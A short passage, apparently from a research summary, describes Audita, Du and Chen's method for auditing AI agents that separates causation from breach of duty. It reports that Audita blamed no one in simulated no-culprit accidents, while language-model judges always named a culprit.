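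Audita also differs from a test of the agent's policy because it checks whether the agent caused harm. An honest agent that happens to choose X for an overpriced order still causes the customer to overpay, so Du and Chen report causation and *breach of duty* separately and hold an agent culpable only if both are present. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, Audita blamed no one. Language models that judged the same accidents named a culprit every time, although their instructions allowed the answer "none".

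A duty in Audita must be checkable from the agent's own messages and the inputs it acted on. "Choose X for 2% of orders" does not work as a duty for a single order, because no single order can violate it. The duty can instead be "Choose the supplier that the verified random number selects." Under Du and Chen's assumptions, an agent that always complied with this duty could never be found culpable, however often the number selected X.
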